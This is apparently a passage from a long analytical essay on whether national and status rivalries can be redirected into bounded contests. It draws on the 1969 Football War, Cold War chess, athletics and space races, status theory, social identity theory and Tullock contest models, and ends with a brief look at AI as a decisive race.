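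But the two governments already had other reasons to fight. By the late 1960s roughly 300,000 people from crowded El Salvador had settled in Honduras, many of them farming land they did not own. Honduras began to evict them under a land reform, and thousands were returning home with stories of abuse before the last match. The countries also disputed parts of their border. El Salvador would still have had the refugees and the grievance without the football, but if there had been no evictions, the matches would probably have led only to a riot and some angry newspaper articles. Much the same happened in 2009, when World Cup qualifying matches between Egypt and Algeria led to a diplomatic dispute but not a war.

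The matches were therefore at most a trigger for the war. They may still have mattered, because crowds that had just watched foreigners insult their flag and players were unlikely to reward a government for compromising. Winning did not calm El Salvador, which won the deciding match 3-2 on 27 June and invaded Honduras on 14 July. Lippmann would have pointed out that a football match could not settle who was entitled to live on Honduran land.

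### The 2026 World Cup and Bertoli's reforms

The United States was at war with Iran in 2026 and was also hosting a World Cup for which Iran had qualified. Before the tournament, Cha and Lim (2026), in *The 2026 World Cup*, counted the pairs of teams whose countries were in active conflict, including territorial disputes and broken diplomatic relations. There were four such pairs among the 48 teams, or 0.35 percent of all possible pairings, and the draw had put the two teams in each pair in different groups. Such adversaries had met only four times in World Cup history. If enemies hardly ever play each other, the World Cup can do little to replace the particular conflicts between them.

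Nobody has yet produced sound evidence of how the 2026 tournament affected relations between states. Kapoor, in *World Cup 2026*, written during the tournament, argues that football gives people a respectable way to express nationalism and gives countries such as Morocco a recognition that their armies and economies do not. This plausibly explains why people care so much about the result, but Kapoor doesn't measure what they do afterwards. Bertoli's comparisons cover the two years after a World Cup, so a similar study of 2026 will have to wait.

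Bertoli would keep these tournaments, because he thinks the peace they bring within countries could outweigh the harm they do between them. He has proposed three changes, the first of which is to stop rivals, and countries with military disputes, from playing each other. Football already does some of this through bans and withdrawals. GIS Reports' *The diplomacy and realist politics of the World Cup* lists several, including Russia's suspension since 2022 and the refusal of Indonesia, Egypt and Sudan to play Israel in qualifying for the 1958 World Cup. A wider rule might prevent an occasional crisis, but it would not address Bertoli's main finding, that countries became more aggressive after qualifying, whoever their opponents were. The wider rule would also have ruled out the 1998 match at which Iran's players gave the Americans white roses. Cha and Lim think such gestures help only when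 diplomats are already talking, as they were when American table-tennis players visited China in 1971.

He would also bar countries involved in nationalist conflicts from hosting. This seems sensible given how Hitler used the 1936 Olympics, but Bertoli's comparison of countries that narrowly qualified for the World Cup with those that narrowly missed cannot test it, because hosts normally qualify automatically.

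The most radical proposal is for countries to play as small regional blocs, as Europeans do in golf's Ryder Cup against the United States. It is the only one of the three that would change which group people cheer for, so it ought to work best if national identity causes the trouble. But blocs would probably also lose the benefit that Depetris-Chauvin and colleagues found, since that came from seeing one's own country win, and supporters might not care about the blocs at all. Orwell had a similar idea, which was to send the Russians a second-rate team that was sure to lose and that nobody could claim represented Britain. That would have avoided the ill-will, but only by removing the honour at stake, and national rivals would then have no reason to compete through sport instead.

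## What did Cold War contests in chess, sport and space achieve?

Hostile countries seldom meet at the World Cup, but the United States and the Soviet Union competed for more than thirty years in chess, athletics and space. Both governments presented these contests as tests of communism against capitalism, and the two countries never fought an open war with each other. The contests could have helped to keep the peace only if they replaced some of the military rivalry, and they could as easily have reinforced it.

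### Chess

The Soviet state chess programme began as military training. *Storming Fortresses* (Hudson, 2013) traces it to the civil war that followed the 1917 revolution, when Aleksandr Il'in-Zhenevskii, a Bolshevik official and chess master, introduced the game into the training of recruits because he thought it taught boldness, will power and strategy. In the 1920s the Communist Party promoted chess among workers to raise their cultural level, and by the mid-1930s it also wanted champions who would advertise Soviet culture abroad. Chess nevertheless kept its military purpose. In the 1960s marshals and ordinary soldiers still competed in an annual Red Army championship, which suggests that the Soviets did not see chess as an alternative to the army.

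Soviet players held the world chess title from 1948 to 1972, and every challenger before Bobby Fischer was Soviet too. Moul and Nye (2009), in *Did the Soviets collude?*, found that tournament results were consistent with Soviet players agreeing to draw with each other to save their effort for foreign opponents. In simulations of the five most important qualifying tournaments, Soviet players won all five 60 percent of the time if they colluded and 25 percent of the time if they didn't, so they had a fair chance even without colluding.

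Fischer, an American, beat Boris Spassky in Reykjavik in 1972 by 12½ points to 8½. He had been refusing to travel until Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, telephoned and told him America wanted him to "go over there and beat the Russians". Unredacted's *Henry Kissinger Jokes About Making a Pawn of Bobby Fischer* (2013) credits the call with changing his mind, and reports that Kissinger was entertaining the Soviet ambassador in California at the time. A British financier had also just doubled the prize money, which may have influenced Fischer at least as much as the call.

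The Soviet effort was much larger. Nikolai Krogius, one of Spassky's coaches, described it in a memoir that Spektrowski translates in *Preparing for the match against Fischer*. Grandmasters at a training camp studied about 500 of Fischer's games, a committee of eight leading players gave advice, and the state paid Spassky a minister's salary. The team also included KGB operatives under false identities, according to Kirkus Reviews. Spassky ignored most of the advice and played a lot of tennis.

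When Spassky came home, officials cut his salary and the KGB watched him more closely, according to The Moscow Times' *Strategy Games*. But his defeat had no visible effect on Soviet policy towards the United States. Nixon had gone to Moscow in May 1972 to sign the first treaties limiting nuclear arms, and the US Senate approved one of them in August, in the middle of the match. Prospect's *Match of the century* (2004) criticises David Edmonds and John Eidinow's book about the match for treating it both as a Cold War confrontation and as an event of détente, the easing of tension in the 1970s. Both descriptions seem fair. Violence continued during détente. In April, in a telephone call published by the National Security Archive, Nixon and Kissinger celebrated a million pounds of bombs dropped in Vietnam, while the Soviet Union was arming North Vietnam.

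The Soviet Union recovered the world chess title in 1975 because Fischer would not defend it under the existing rules. The new champion, Anatoly Karpov, still wanted to prove himself by playing Fischer, and Filipino organisers offered a prize fund of $3 million. Klimentov's *Cold War on the Chessboard* shows from Soviet archives that Party officials turned the match down in 1976 and early 1977, apparently because a defeat would have cast doubt on Karpov's title. A government that competes for rank may therefore avoid contests that put its rank at risk.

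### Track meets, medals and boycotts

American and Soviet athletics teams first met in Moscow in July 1958. The American men won by 126 points to 109 and the Soviet women by 63 to 44. Americans preferred to count these as separate results, while the Soviet hosts added them up and announced a victory by 172 to 170, so both sides could claim to have won.

In July 1962 the fourth meeting drew about 150,000 people to Stanford over two days, and the athletes ended it by walking around the stadium arm in arm. Three months later, during the Cuban missile crisis, their governments came closer to nuclear war than at any other time. In 1966 the Soviet team withdrew from a meeting in Los Angeles to protest the Vietnam War. The friendliness among the athletes was real, but it depended on relations between their governments and did little to change them.

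The Olympics mattered more to both governments. The Human Rights Foundation's *A History of Sports & Dictators, Part 4* reports that the Soviet Union won the most gold medals at six of the nine Summer Games it entered, with unprecedented state investment. In 1972, nine days after Fischer's victory, the Soviet basketball team beat the Americans in the Olympic final after officials had the last three seconds replayed. The American players refused their silver medals. The game caused the kind of ill-will that Orwell attributed to international sport, but it did not end détente.

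After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, President Carter led a boycott of the 1980 Moscow Olympics. He also stopped grain sales, asked the Senate to delay an arms treaty and sought more money for defence, so the boycott accompanied military measures rather than replacing them. The Soviet troops stayed until 1989. The Soviet Union and most of its allies then boycotted the 1984 Games in Los Angeles. Each host won a huge number of gold medals, but its main rival's absence made them less convincing as evidence of superiority.

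The contests also had harmful by-products. East Germany, a Soviet ally that finished second in the Olympic medal table in 1976, ran a secret state programme that gave steroids to thousands of athletes. Some were teenage girls whose coaches told them the pills were vitamins, and many later became seriously ill. This was far less terrible than a war, but the victims included children who had not consented.

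### Sputnik and the Moon

The space race was hard to separate from the arms race. On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket its engineers had designed to carry a nuclear warhead to America. Thirty-eight days earlier it had announced the test of a missile that it said could reach any part of the globe. Barnhart (2022), in *Emerging Technologies, Prestige Motivations and the Dynamics of International Competition*, notes that the foreign press paid this announcement little attention. Sputnik did little more than transmit a radio signal, but people all over the world could pick it up on their radios, and the satellite advertised the missile better than the test had.

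The Americans used military rockets too. They launched their first satellite on a modified ballistic missile and put their first astronauts into orbit on another. Marvin points out in *Towards a More Crowded Heavens?* that space programmes still let governments gain prestige from rocket development that they would probably pay for anyway.

Barnhart distinguishes a prestige race of this kind from an ordinary arms race. States in an arms race look for weapons that remedy a military weakness, and may keep them secret, while those in a prestige race need feats that few others can match and that ordinary people will notice and understand. American experts learned nothing new about Soviet missiles from Sputnik, but that didn't reassure the public.

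President Eisenhower tried something close to redirection. He regarded Sputnik as a stunt and asked why America should not "channel the struggle" into fields where it excelled, such as farming, industry and trade. The press thought this was feeble. Barnhart's explanation is that the first mover tends to choose the arena. Once people abroad had taken satellites as the measure of technical leadership, American success in farming or trade could not restore the country's reputation for it. Eisenhower's alternative therefore did not meet the second of the four conditions for redirection.

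Eisenhower gave way, partly by asking Congress for an extra $1.3 billion to speed up missile programmes. He admitted that two-thirds of the money was more to steady public opinion than to meet a real need. His admission is the clearest evidence that the prestige contest fed the arms race.

In April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first human in space, and in May John F. Kennedy committed the United States to landing a man on the Moon. He wanted to get there before the Russians, and told the head of NASA, the civilian space agency, that he was "not that interested in space". He said that he would have chosen something on earth, such as taking the salt out of seawater, if it had been equally dramatic, and that he would trade space for medical programmes or foreign aid if Congress would fund them.

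The Apollo Moon programme did less for weapons than Sputnik's rocket had. Its boosters were much bigger than any warhead required, and they burned liquid fuel while the American military was moving to solid-fuelled missiles. But there is no sign that Apollo took money from the armed forces. It cost over 4 percent of the federal budget at its peak, compared with 43 percent for defence in 1965, and the programmes that Kennedy complained of wrecking to pay for it were domestic.

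Sputnik probably made the rivalry safer in one unintended way. It flew over other countries without their permission, which helped to establish that any country's satellites could do the same. Eisenhower's officials wanted that precedent for their own spy satellites. Such satellites later allowed each side to count the other's missiles and check that it was keeping to arms treaties.

### Did tension fall when the contests were most intense?

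| Years | Contests | Crises and arms |
|---|---|---|
| 1957–58 | Sputnik; first US–Soviet track meeting | First Soviet intercontinental missile; Soviet ultimatum over Berlin |
| 1961 | Gagarin's flight; Kennedy's Moon speech; third track meeting | Failed US-backed invasion of Cuba; Berlin Wall; largest nuclear explosion ever |
| 1962 | Stanford track meeting; two Soviet spacecraft in orbit together | Cuban missile crisis |
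| 1963–69 | Apollo spending peaks; Moon landing | Nuclear test ban; Vietnam War; Soviet long-range missiles rise from under 100 to over 1,000 |
| 1972 | Fischer–Spassky; disputed basketball final | First nuclear arms limits; heavy bombing of North Vietnam |
| 1980–84 | Olympic boycotts | Afghan war; new American and Soviet missiles in Europe |

The years from 1957 to 1962 were probably the most dangerous of the Cold War, when they should have been among the calmest if the contests had been absorbing the rivalry. American defence spending rose from about $45 billion to $52 billion over the period, although it fell a little as a share of a growing economy. In January 1960 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that he would cut his armed forces by a third because he was relying on nuclear missiles instead. He suspended the cut in July 1961, three months after Gagarin's flight. Later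 that month Kennedy asked Congress for another $3.2 billion for defence, two months after his Moon speech.

Prestige won in space may even have helped to bring about the Cuban missile crisis. Khrushchev used his successes in space to exaggerate his missile strength, and Kennedy won the 1960 election partly by warning of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. America was actually ahead, and Kennedy increased its lead. Khrushchev put shorter-range missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for his lack of long-range ones, but also to protect Cuba from invasion. Both countries would have built missiles without Sputnik, so the space race was at most one of several causes of the crisis.

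The mid-1960s fit the idea of substitution better. American defence spending fell by about 8 percent in 1965, when spending on Apollo was close to its peak, and relations had improved enough by 1963 for Kennedy to suggest a joint Moon mission with the Soviet Union. But that improvement followed the Cuban missile crisis, and the Vietnam War soon pushed defence spending up again. In the early 1980s there were fewer contests and more tension, which is consistent with substitution, but the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan came before the Olympic boycotts and caused the first of them.

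Intense, popular contests were not enough to prevent a grave crisis, and officials sometimes responded to a loss of prestige by buying missiles. The worst years of the Cold War might still have been worse without the contests. Their net effect can't be determined from the history, because there was no similar pair of superpowers without such contests for comparison. Barnhart leaves open whether prestige races make conflict more or less likely.

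### An invitation to play table tennis

The table-tennis matches between China and the United States in 1971 are the sporting event that people most often credit with making peace, but they were barely a contest. In April that year, at the world championships in Japan, an American player got on the Chinese team's bus, and one of the Chinese stars gave him a silk picture. Within days Mao Zedong, China's leader, invited the American team to China, which had had almost no contact with the United States for two decades. The Chinese players were far stronger than their visitors, and their slogan was "friendship first, competition second".

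The American and Chinese governments already wanted to talk. Chinese and Soviet troops had fought on their border in 1969, which gave Mao a reason to seek a powerful friend. Nixon had been relaxing restrictions on trade and travel, and he and the Chinese had been passing messages through Pakistan. In December 1970, Mao had told an American journalist that Nixon would be welcome. The invitation was useful because it was public but committed neither government to anything. If the public in either country had reacted badly, its government could have said that it was only table tennis.

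Nixon replied by easing the trade embargo on the day China's premier received the players. Kissinger flew secretly to Beijing in July, and Nixon followed in February 1972. The table tennis probably made the opening to China easier to explain to the American public, and may have brought it forward. But it did not redirect a rivalry into a harmless contest, since no national honour depended on the score.

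### Waste, leadership and deterrence

Scholars disagree about what governments gained from spending on prestige. Gilady, in *The Price of Prestige*, compares flashy space programmes to Veblen goods, luxuries for which demand rises with the price. On her account, the waste serves a purpose because poorer rivals cannot copy it. If so, a cheap contest is unlikely to satisfy a great power. Gilady also counts some weapons as Veblen goods, such as expensive systems that a country does not need and cannot maintain. Spending on these ought to be the easiest part of a military budget to redirect. But a review from the Independent Institute points out that many countries that acquire aircraft carriers also pursue manned spaceflight, as we would expect if the two were complements.

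Paul Musgrave and Daniel Nexon, in a 2018 article that Barnhart cites, think Kennedy had a more useful aim. They argue that Soviet successes had cast doubt on America's claim to lead its allies and the newly independent countries, and that Apollo was meant to restore it. The worry had some basis. French support for neutrality rose from 39 percent in 1957 to 57 percent in October 1958, though Charles de Gaulle's return to power that year may explain part of the rise. Their argument also helps explain why Nixon decided to end the Moon landings once America had won the race.

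It also fits the way American officials presented Apollo. According to Undark (2020), they played down national greatness and talked about global unity when polls showed that foreigners disliked hearing about American greatness. But if Apollo was a bid for leadership, it was part of the struggle for power and gave Kennedy no reason to hold back elsewhere. He increased the number of American military advisers in South Vietnam from under 1,000 to about 16,000 while NASA was working on the Moon rocket.

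Other historians credit nuclear weapons with much of the peace between the superpowers. John Lewis Gaddis made this argument in 1986, along with several other explanations. If neither side could risk a direct war, they could race to the Moon fairly safely, and would have avoided such a war without the race. Eisenhower's reaction to Sputnik supports this argument, as he stayed calm because he knew that America could still destroy Russia. The location of the fighting also supports it. The contests continued for decades, yet the superpowers sent troops or weapons to wars in Korea, Vietnam, Angola and Afghanistan, where the nuclear threat restrained them much less.

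Without that threat, countries could compete in science and still fight each other, as an older rivalry shows. *Big Science and the Transits of Venus*, a chapter of Gilady's book, calls the efforts to observe Venus crossing the face of the Sun the "first race to space". Britain and France both sent astronomers across the world for the transit of 1761, during the Seven Years' War. A French frigate attacked the ship carrying two of the British observers, Charles Mason and Jeremiah Dixon, and killed eleven of its crew.

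## Can more ways of winning status leave everyone better off?

Eisenhower proposed competing in farming, industry and trade, fields in which America expected to win. The Soviet Union could have kept its lead in satellites. If Americans and Soviets had each cared most about the field in which their own country excelled, both could have thought themselves ahead, and neither would have needed to catch up. Economists and philosophers have long argued about whether competition for status can work like this, though they have mostly considered individuals.

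### Why status looks zero-sum

A contest is zero-sum if one side can gain only what the other loses. The economist Fred Hirsch, who introduced the term "positional good" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), thought economic growth could never satisfy the demand for positional goods. Growth can give every household a car, but it can't put more than a tenth of households in the top tenth. Education was one of his main examples. A degree moves its holder up the queue for jobs only if the people ahead don't get a better one. If everybody pays for another two years of study, the queue stays in the same order.

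Robert Frank, an economist at Cornell University, used this argument to make a case for taxation. In *Are Positional Externalities Different?* he argues that competition for position not only hurts people's feelings but also imposes large economic costs on others, who cannot easily avoid them. For instance, when some families bid up the price of houses near good schools, others must pay more or accept a worse school, yet half of all children still attend below-average schools. Frank proposes a tax modelled on the charges that governments impose on polluters.

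*Contests for Status* (Moldovanu, Sela and Shi, 2007) defines a person's status as the number of people ranked below them minus the number ranked above. Status is zero-sum under this definition, because the scores add up to zero for any ranking of any number of people. Four people in strict order, for example, get 3, 1, −1 and −3.

However, people want some positional goods for reasons other than status. The philosopher Chris Bertram, commenting on a blog post in 2006, recalled that Hirsch's examples included houses in places of great natural beauty. People want such houses because they are good to live in, so someone outbid by richer buyers loses out whatever he thinks of his rank, and new honours would not get him the house.

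### Different people, different scales

The American philosopher Robert Nozick accepted much of this in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a man in an isolated mountain village who can sink 15 basketball shots out of 150, while his neighbours can sink only one. The man thinks he is very good until Jerry West, a professional star, arrives. Nozick concluded that we have no standard for doing something well apart from how well other people do it.

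But people judge themselves on many dimensions and need not agree on which ones matter. In Nozick's sketch, everyone has a score on each dimension and gives it a personal weight. If people give extra weight to whatever they do well, they can all place themselves near the top without anyone being wrong about the scores. Nozick therefore thought a society could best avoid widespread differences in self-esteem by having no common weighting. Making everyone equal in wealth would not help, because people would then compare their looks or intelligence instead. With fewer dimensions left, more people would find they did badly on all of them.

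Nozick also doubted that anyone could plan such a change. If a campaign to stop people caring about some dimension of status became popular, people would start to rank one another by how much they had contributed to it. He saw this as a drawback, but a scheme to redirect status rivalry needs more or less this effect.

In *Choosing the Right Pond* (1985), Frank agreed that people have some choice over whom they compare themselves with, but argued that no one can rank high in a group unless others rank lower. He used this to explain why firms often pay their best workers less than they contribute and their worst workers more. In his account, the best workers accept lower pay in return for high rank, and the worst need extra pay to accept low rank. Frank (2005) wrote that local rank matters most because, in our evolutionary past, falling behind a nearby rival could be fatal.

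The American writer Will Wilkinson went much further in *Out of position* (2006). He opposed Frank's tax on the grounds that a free society keeps creating new hobbies, churches, musical styles and professions, each with its own ranking. The number of first places can therefore grow without limit, even though each ranking has only one.

### The arithmetic

Suppose the two drivers from the small town are Anna, who wins on the ring road, and Ben, who wins at the drag strip. In each arena the winner scores +1 and the loser −1. Each driver's satisfaction is the average of their two scores, weighted by how much they care about each arena, with weights that add up to 1.

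If Anna and Ben use the same weights as each other, their satisfaction adds up to 0. Each gets 0 if both give each arena 0.5, while if both give the ring road 0.8 and the other arena 0.2, Anna gets 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and Ben gets −0.6. But if each gives 0.8 to the arena they win and 0.2 to the other, both get 0.6, and the total rises to 1.2 without either of them driving faster.

More generally, if Anna gives the ring road a weight of *a* and Ben gives the strip a weight of *b*, the total is 2(*a* + *b* − 1). The total is positive whenever Anna cares more about the ring road than Ben does, and negative if each mainly wants the title the other holds.

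Now suppose the drivers care about the opinion of a crowd that watches both arenas. If the crowd gives the ring road a weight of *c*, Anna gets 2*c* − 1 and Ben gets 1 − 2*c*. The value of *c* affects which driver is happier, but the total is always 0, so they can't both be happy.

| Whose weights count | Anna | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drivers', and both weight the arenas equally | 0 | 0 | 0 |
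| The drivers', and each gives 0.8 to the arena they win | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| The drivers', and each gives 0.8 to the arena they lose | −0.6 | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| A shared crowd's, with 0.8 on the ring road | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Half the crowd's, half their own (0.8 on the arena they win) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

The last row is probably the most realistic. The gain from having different values survives, but it shrinks as the crowd's opinion matters more.

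None of this shows whether the ring road gets safer. In the case where both drivers are happiest, Anna still gives the road a weight of 0.8, so she has a strong reason to keep racing there. A new arena mainly attracts people who were losing in the old one. Ben's move to the new arena therefore makes the road safer only if nobody takes his place as Anna's rival.

### Is there one crowd or many?

The political scientist Henry Farrell's objection to Wilkinson was much like the crowd calculation. In *Class, Flatus, Parties*, Farrell (2006) imagined an office worker whose colleagues despise him but who is a level 75 elf in an online game, and who knows what most people think of that game. He argued that a "meta-ranking" connects all the arenas, which is why a world-class footballer gets invited to parties and a world-class Scrabble player doesn't. When readers challenged him, he conceded that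 people disagree about this ranking and that no complete version exists. But he maintained that adding arenas can make everyone happy only if the arenas are unconnected.

Wilkinson replied that Farrell had confused status with fame. The quarterback of a champion high-school team in a Texas town feels great, and it doesn't bother him that the professional Peyton Manning is a far better player, because he is never in a room with Manning. Wilkinson also thought it was nonsense to ask whether Manning or the Chief Justice of the United States had the higher status, since there is no common scale. He admitted that people find it very hard to stop caring about a scale once they have adopted it.

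A private status scale is not enough either. PopMatters' *Against the case against zero-sum positionality* objects that a kingdom's only resident gets no recognition from ruling it. Joel Turnipseed, who plays the board game Go, made a similar point in a comment on Farrell's post. He estimated that America had about 10,000 active Go players, who still complained that they were too few to establish the game.

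Wilkinson seems largely right about private life, where people can choose their company, and Frank's view that local rank matters most supports him. But his argument depends on the quarterback never meeting Manning. The United States and the Soviet Union had to deal with each other constantly and wanted to impress the same allies and newly independent countries. Two companies that recruit the same engineers and court the same investors are in a similar position. Farrell's picture is closer to the truth for rivals like these.

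People don't treat everything as a contest, though. The blog post *Mea Culpa* summarises surveys by Sara Solnick and David Hemenway, who asked people whether they would rather have more of something than others have, or a larger amount that was still less than others have. Respondents cared about rank most for physical attractiveness and intelligence, and least for holidays, health and safety. A person's own safety is different from a company's reputation for safety, but the result suggests that organisers will find some arenas much harder to create than others.

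### Do people change what they value?

In the 1980s the American psychologist Abraham Tesser developed the self-evaluation maintenance model, which describes how people react when someone close to them outperforms them. Their reaction depends on whether the activity matters to their view of themselves. We enjoy a friend's success at something unimportant to us, because we can share in it, but the same success hurts if it is at something we pride ourselves on. Tesser predicted that people who are hurt in this way would come to care less about the activity, become less close to the friend, or try to make the friend do worse.

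He and his colleagues found some evidence for each of these. Schoolchildren tended to choose friends who did worse than they did at the activities they cared about most, but better at those they cared about less. In a word game, men who believed the game measured important abilities gave harder clues to their friends than to strangers. When they thought little was at stake, they helped their friends more.

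So people do adjust how much weight they give each arena in the direction that Nozick's argument requires. But the word game also shows that a rival who cares about an arena may try to spoil the other side's performance instead of looking for another arena. These were also mild contests in which people had little invested, whereas a company or government may have spent decades and billions on its chosen arena.

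Groups have similar options. Social identity theory, which the psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner set out in 1979, starts from the idea that people want their groups to compare well with others. Members of a low-status group can try to join a higher-status one, which the theory calls mobility. They can also compete with the higher-status group on measures both already value, or promote a new measure on which their own group does well. Tajfel and Turner called this last response social creativity, and of the three it most resembles redirection.

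They took an example from the French psychologist Gérard Lemaine, who had groups of children at a summer camp compete to build the best hut and gave one group worse materials. That group planted a small garden around its hut, then argued with the other group and the adult judges that the garden should count.

Such an attempt must succeed at two stages, according to a passage by Tajfel that the political scientist Steven Ward quotes in the *H-Diplo ISSF Round Table* by Wohlforth, Bajpai and colleagues (2019). The group itself must first value its new characteristic, and then the other group must agree that it is valuable. In the drivers example, Ben must first change his own weights and then persuade the crowd. Eisenhower's proposal failed at both stages.

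### China and Russia

Deborah Larson and Alexei Shevchenko, two American political scientists, have applied social identity theory to states. In 2003 they argued that Mikhail Gorbachev's foreign policy was a case of social creativity. The Soviet Union could not catch up with the West economically, so Gorbachev sought greatness as the leader who would end the arms race and offer the world new principles. In December 1988 he told the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 men.

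The Soviet case may be the best example of a great power seeking status in a new way and competing less in the old, dangerous one. But the Soviet economy was also struggling to pay for the old competition, which could explain most of the cuts even if status played no part.

*Status Seekers* (Larson and Shevchenko, 2010) extended the argument to China and Russia after the Cold War. Larson and Shevchenko's policy brief, *Prestige Matters*, describes how both countries felt excluded from Western clubs in the 1990s and tried to compete with the United States. China fired missiles near Taiwan, and Russia looked for partners against America, but neither gained much prestige. Both then sought prestige in other ways. China hosted talks on North Korea's nuclear programme and proposed a free-trade area with South-East Asia. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, Russia shared intelligence with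 the United States, accepted American bases in Central Asia and gave up its own bases in Cuba and Vietnam.

Russia's cooperation did not last. Larson and Shevchenko blame American indifference to Russia's standing, as when the United States invaded Iraq without consulting Moscow and supported revolutions in neighbouring countries. They advised Washington to offer recognition through summits, formal partnerships and shared leadership of new institutions, and to avoid humiliating either country.

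Ward thinks this misreads the psychology. In Tajfel and Turner's theory, mobility means that an individual leaves one group for another, as when a worker's child becomes a lawyer. A state can't do this because it can't leave itself. But Larson and Shevchenko treat a state's admission to an elite club as mobility, and they expect states to turn to military competition when the club keeps them out. Ward argues in *Lost in Translation* (2017) that the original theory instead implies that competition for status should become military when states regard military power as a mark of status and their leaders believe they can gain more of it.

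The history gives Ward some support. Germany started building battleships and seeking colonies for status in the 1890s, but its leaders did not despair of British recognition until almost two decades later. Japan also began its empire before it concluded that the Western powers would never treat it as an equal. Ward believes that such despair instead strengthens politicians at home who want to reject the existing order altogether. This is how he explains Japan's departure from the League of Nations.

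If Ward is right, giving a rival more respect is not enough to redirect it. Germany wanted battleships because everybody agreed that great powers had them, and more respect from Britain would not have changed that. Redirecting a rival would require changing the shared view of what makes a country great, which is much harder for any one government than showing respect.

The approach has other difficulties. Ward (2019), in *Logics of stratified identity management in world politics*, complains that researchers apply findings about individuals to states as though a state were one person. Kanti Bajpai, another contributor to the round table, asks how anyone could tell whether China is building aircraft carriers for status or for security. *Fears of Falling Short versus Anxieties of Decline* (2020) adds that existing theories couldn't explain why Russia had sought status more aggressively than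 China, and suggests that a declining power takes more risks than a rising one.

Russia's later attacks on Ukraine don't settle the matter. Larson and Shevchenko could say that Washington never properly followed their advice, while their critics could answer that Russia wanted Ukraine itself and would not have accepted any number of summits instead.

### More ranks in the same arena

An organiser who already controls an arena can create more ways to win by dividing it into more ranks, as armies and museums do. The Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, for example, offered companies eight classes of membership, depending on how much they gave.

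Moldovanu and colleagues asked how many classes an organiser should create to get the most effort from people who compete only for status. In their model, each contestant has an ability between 0 and 1 that only they know, and effort is easier for those with more ability. The organiser announces the classes, contestants choose how hard to work, and the organiser sorts them into the classes by output. As before, each contestant's reward is the number of people in lower classes minus the number in higher ones.

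The top class should always contain exactly one person. Splitting a top class of two would reduce the effort of those who fell to second place, but the most able would more than make up for it by trying harder. The number of classes below depends on how common talent is. Where able people are fairly plentiful, everybody should have a separate rank. (The exact condition is that the distribution of ability has an increasing hazard rate, meaning that among people of at least a given ability, the proportion at just that level rises with the level.) If outstanding talent is rare enough, the organiser should single out one winner and treat everyone else alike.

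Suppose there are four contestants and all levels of ability are equally likely. Four ranks produce an expected total effort of 4 units, while two classes of two people produce 3.2 units, or 80 percent as much. Moldovanu and colleagues prove that the best two-class arrangement produces at least half of the maximum effort whenever the condition about talent holds. A division into members and fellows may therefore be good enough if finer distinctions are difficult to make.

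These results depend on the best performer always winning. In *Status classification by lottery contests*, effort improves the chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it, and the best design then puts more people in the higher classes than in the lower ones.

The extra ranks don't make the contestants better off as a group, because their rewards still add up to zero and they work harder to get them. In the example with four ranks, their effort leaves them at least 4 units worse off in total than if there had been no contest. The benefit goes to people who use what the contestants produce. This can be a good reason to create honours for useful work, but it isn't the benefit that Wilkinson promised. The model also implies that someone who wanted less effort in a dangerous arena should make its rankings coarser. If everyone there belongs to a single class, nobody has a reason to compete for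 status.

### An arena that decides the others

Anna and Ben can both be satisfied only if Anna can't take Ben's title at the drag strip. Suppose instead that whoever wins on the ring road gets control of the strip and decides who wins there. Anna then scores +1 in both arenas and Ben scores −1 in both. However they weight the arenas, she gets 1 and he gets −1, for a total of 0, so having different values no longer helps, even without a shared crowd.

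Some people make this kind of claim about advanced AI. Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. DeepMind, the AI company that Google bought in 2014, long described its mission as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. If a lead in AI brings a lead, perhaps a lasting one, in medicine, science, business and war, a country can't choose medicine as its own arena and leave AI to others.

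Ben might start racing even if he isn't certain that the winner on the ring road will take the strip as well. Let *p* be the chance that this happens, and let both drivers keep their weight of 0.8 on the arena they now win. Their expected total satisfaction falls from 1.2 to 1.2(1 − *p*), but Ben bears almost all the risk. His expected satisfaction is 0.6 − 1.6*p*, which drops below zero once *p* exceeds 37.5 percent. He may therefore decide that he has to beat Anna on the ring road even if he cares very little about being the fastest driver there.

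The claim about AI may be exaggerated, since rivals can copy discoveries, and a country also needs hospitals and factories to make use of them. Spectators can also protect some contests by refusing to count machines as competitors. A computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, yet people still compete for the human title and admire whoever holds it, because they care who made the moves. But patients who need a cancer drug care mainly about whether it works, so a country that wanted to be known for its medicine would still have to worry about who was ahead in AI.

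## What keeps a contest from turning into a dangerous race?

Racing at the drag strip is a bounded contest because the stakes are limited, the rules are agreed, and Friday's loser can race again a week later. In a decisive race, the winner gains a lasting advantage that later rounds cannot undo. A race on the ring road would be decisive if the winner also took control of the strip. Contest theory, the branch of economics that studies how hard people compete for prizes, helps explain why people in decisive races are tempted to take dangerous shortcuts, even when the total prize is no larger than in a bounded contest.

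### One prize or twenty

The standard model of a contest comes from the economist Gordon Tullock. Two players compete for a prize worth *v*. One puts in effort *x* and the other *y*, both measured in the same units as the prize. *Minimal Effort in Micro-Founded Tullock Contests* (Lagziel, 2025) gives the usual definition, in which each player's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort. The first player's expected payoff is then *vx*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*.

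One more unit of effort costs a player 1 and adds *vy*/(*x* + *y*)² to expected winnings, so the player gains by trying harder until that amount falls to 1. Two equally able players end up making the same effort, so *y* = *x* and the condition becomes *v*/(4*x*) = 1. Each player therefore spends a quarter of the prize.

If the prize is 100, each player spends 25, wins half the time and comes out 25 ahead on average. If the organiser instead holds 20 separate rounds with a prize of 5 in each, each player spends 1.25 a round, which again adds up to 25. The condition in *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (2026) also implies that equal players each spend a quarter of the stake in each battle. *Equilibrium Architecture in Multi-Battle Contests with Count-Dependent Prizes* (2026) proves that two players who fight many identical battles at once for one fixed prize spread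 their effort evenly across them. An organiser who wants people to work hard can therefore split the prize without reducing their total effort.

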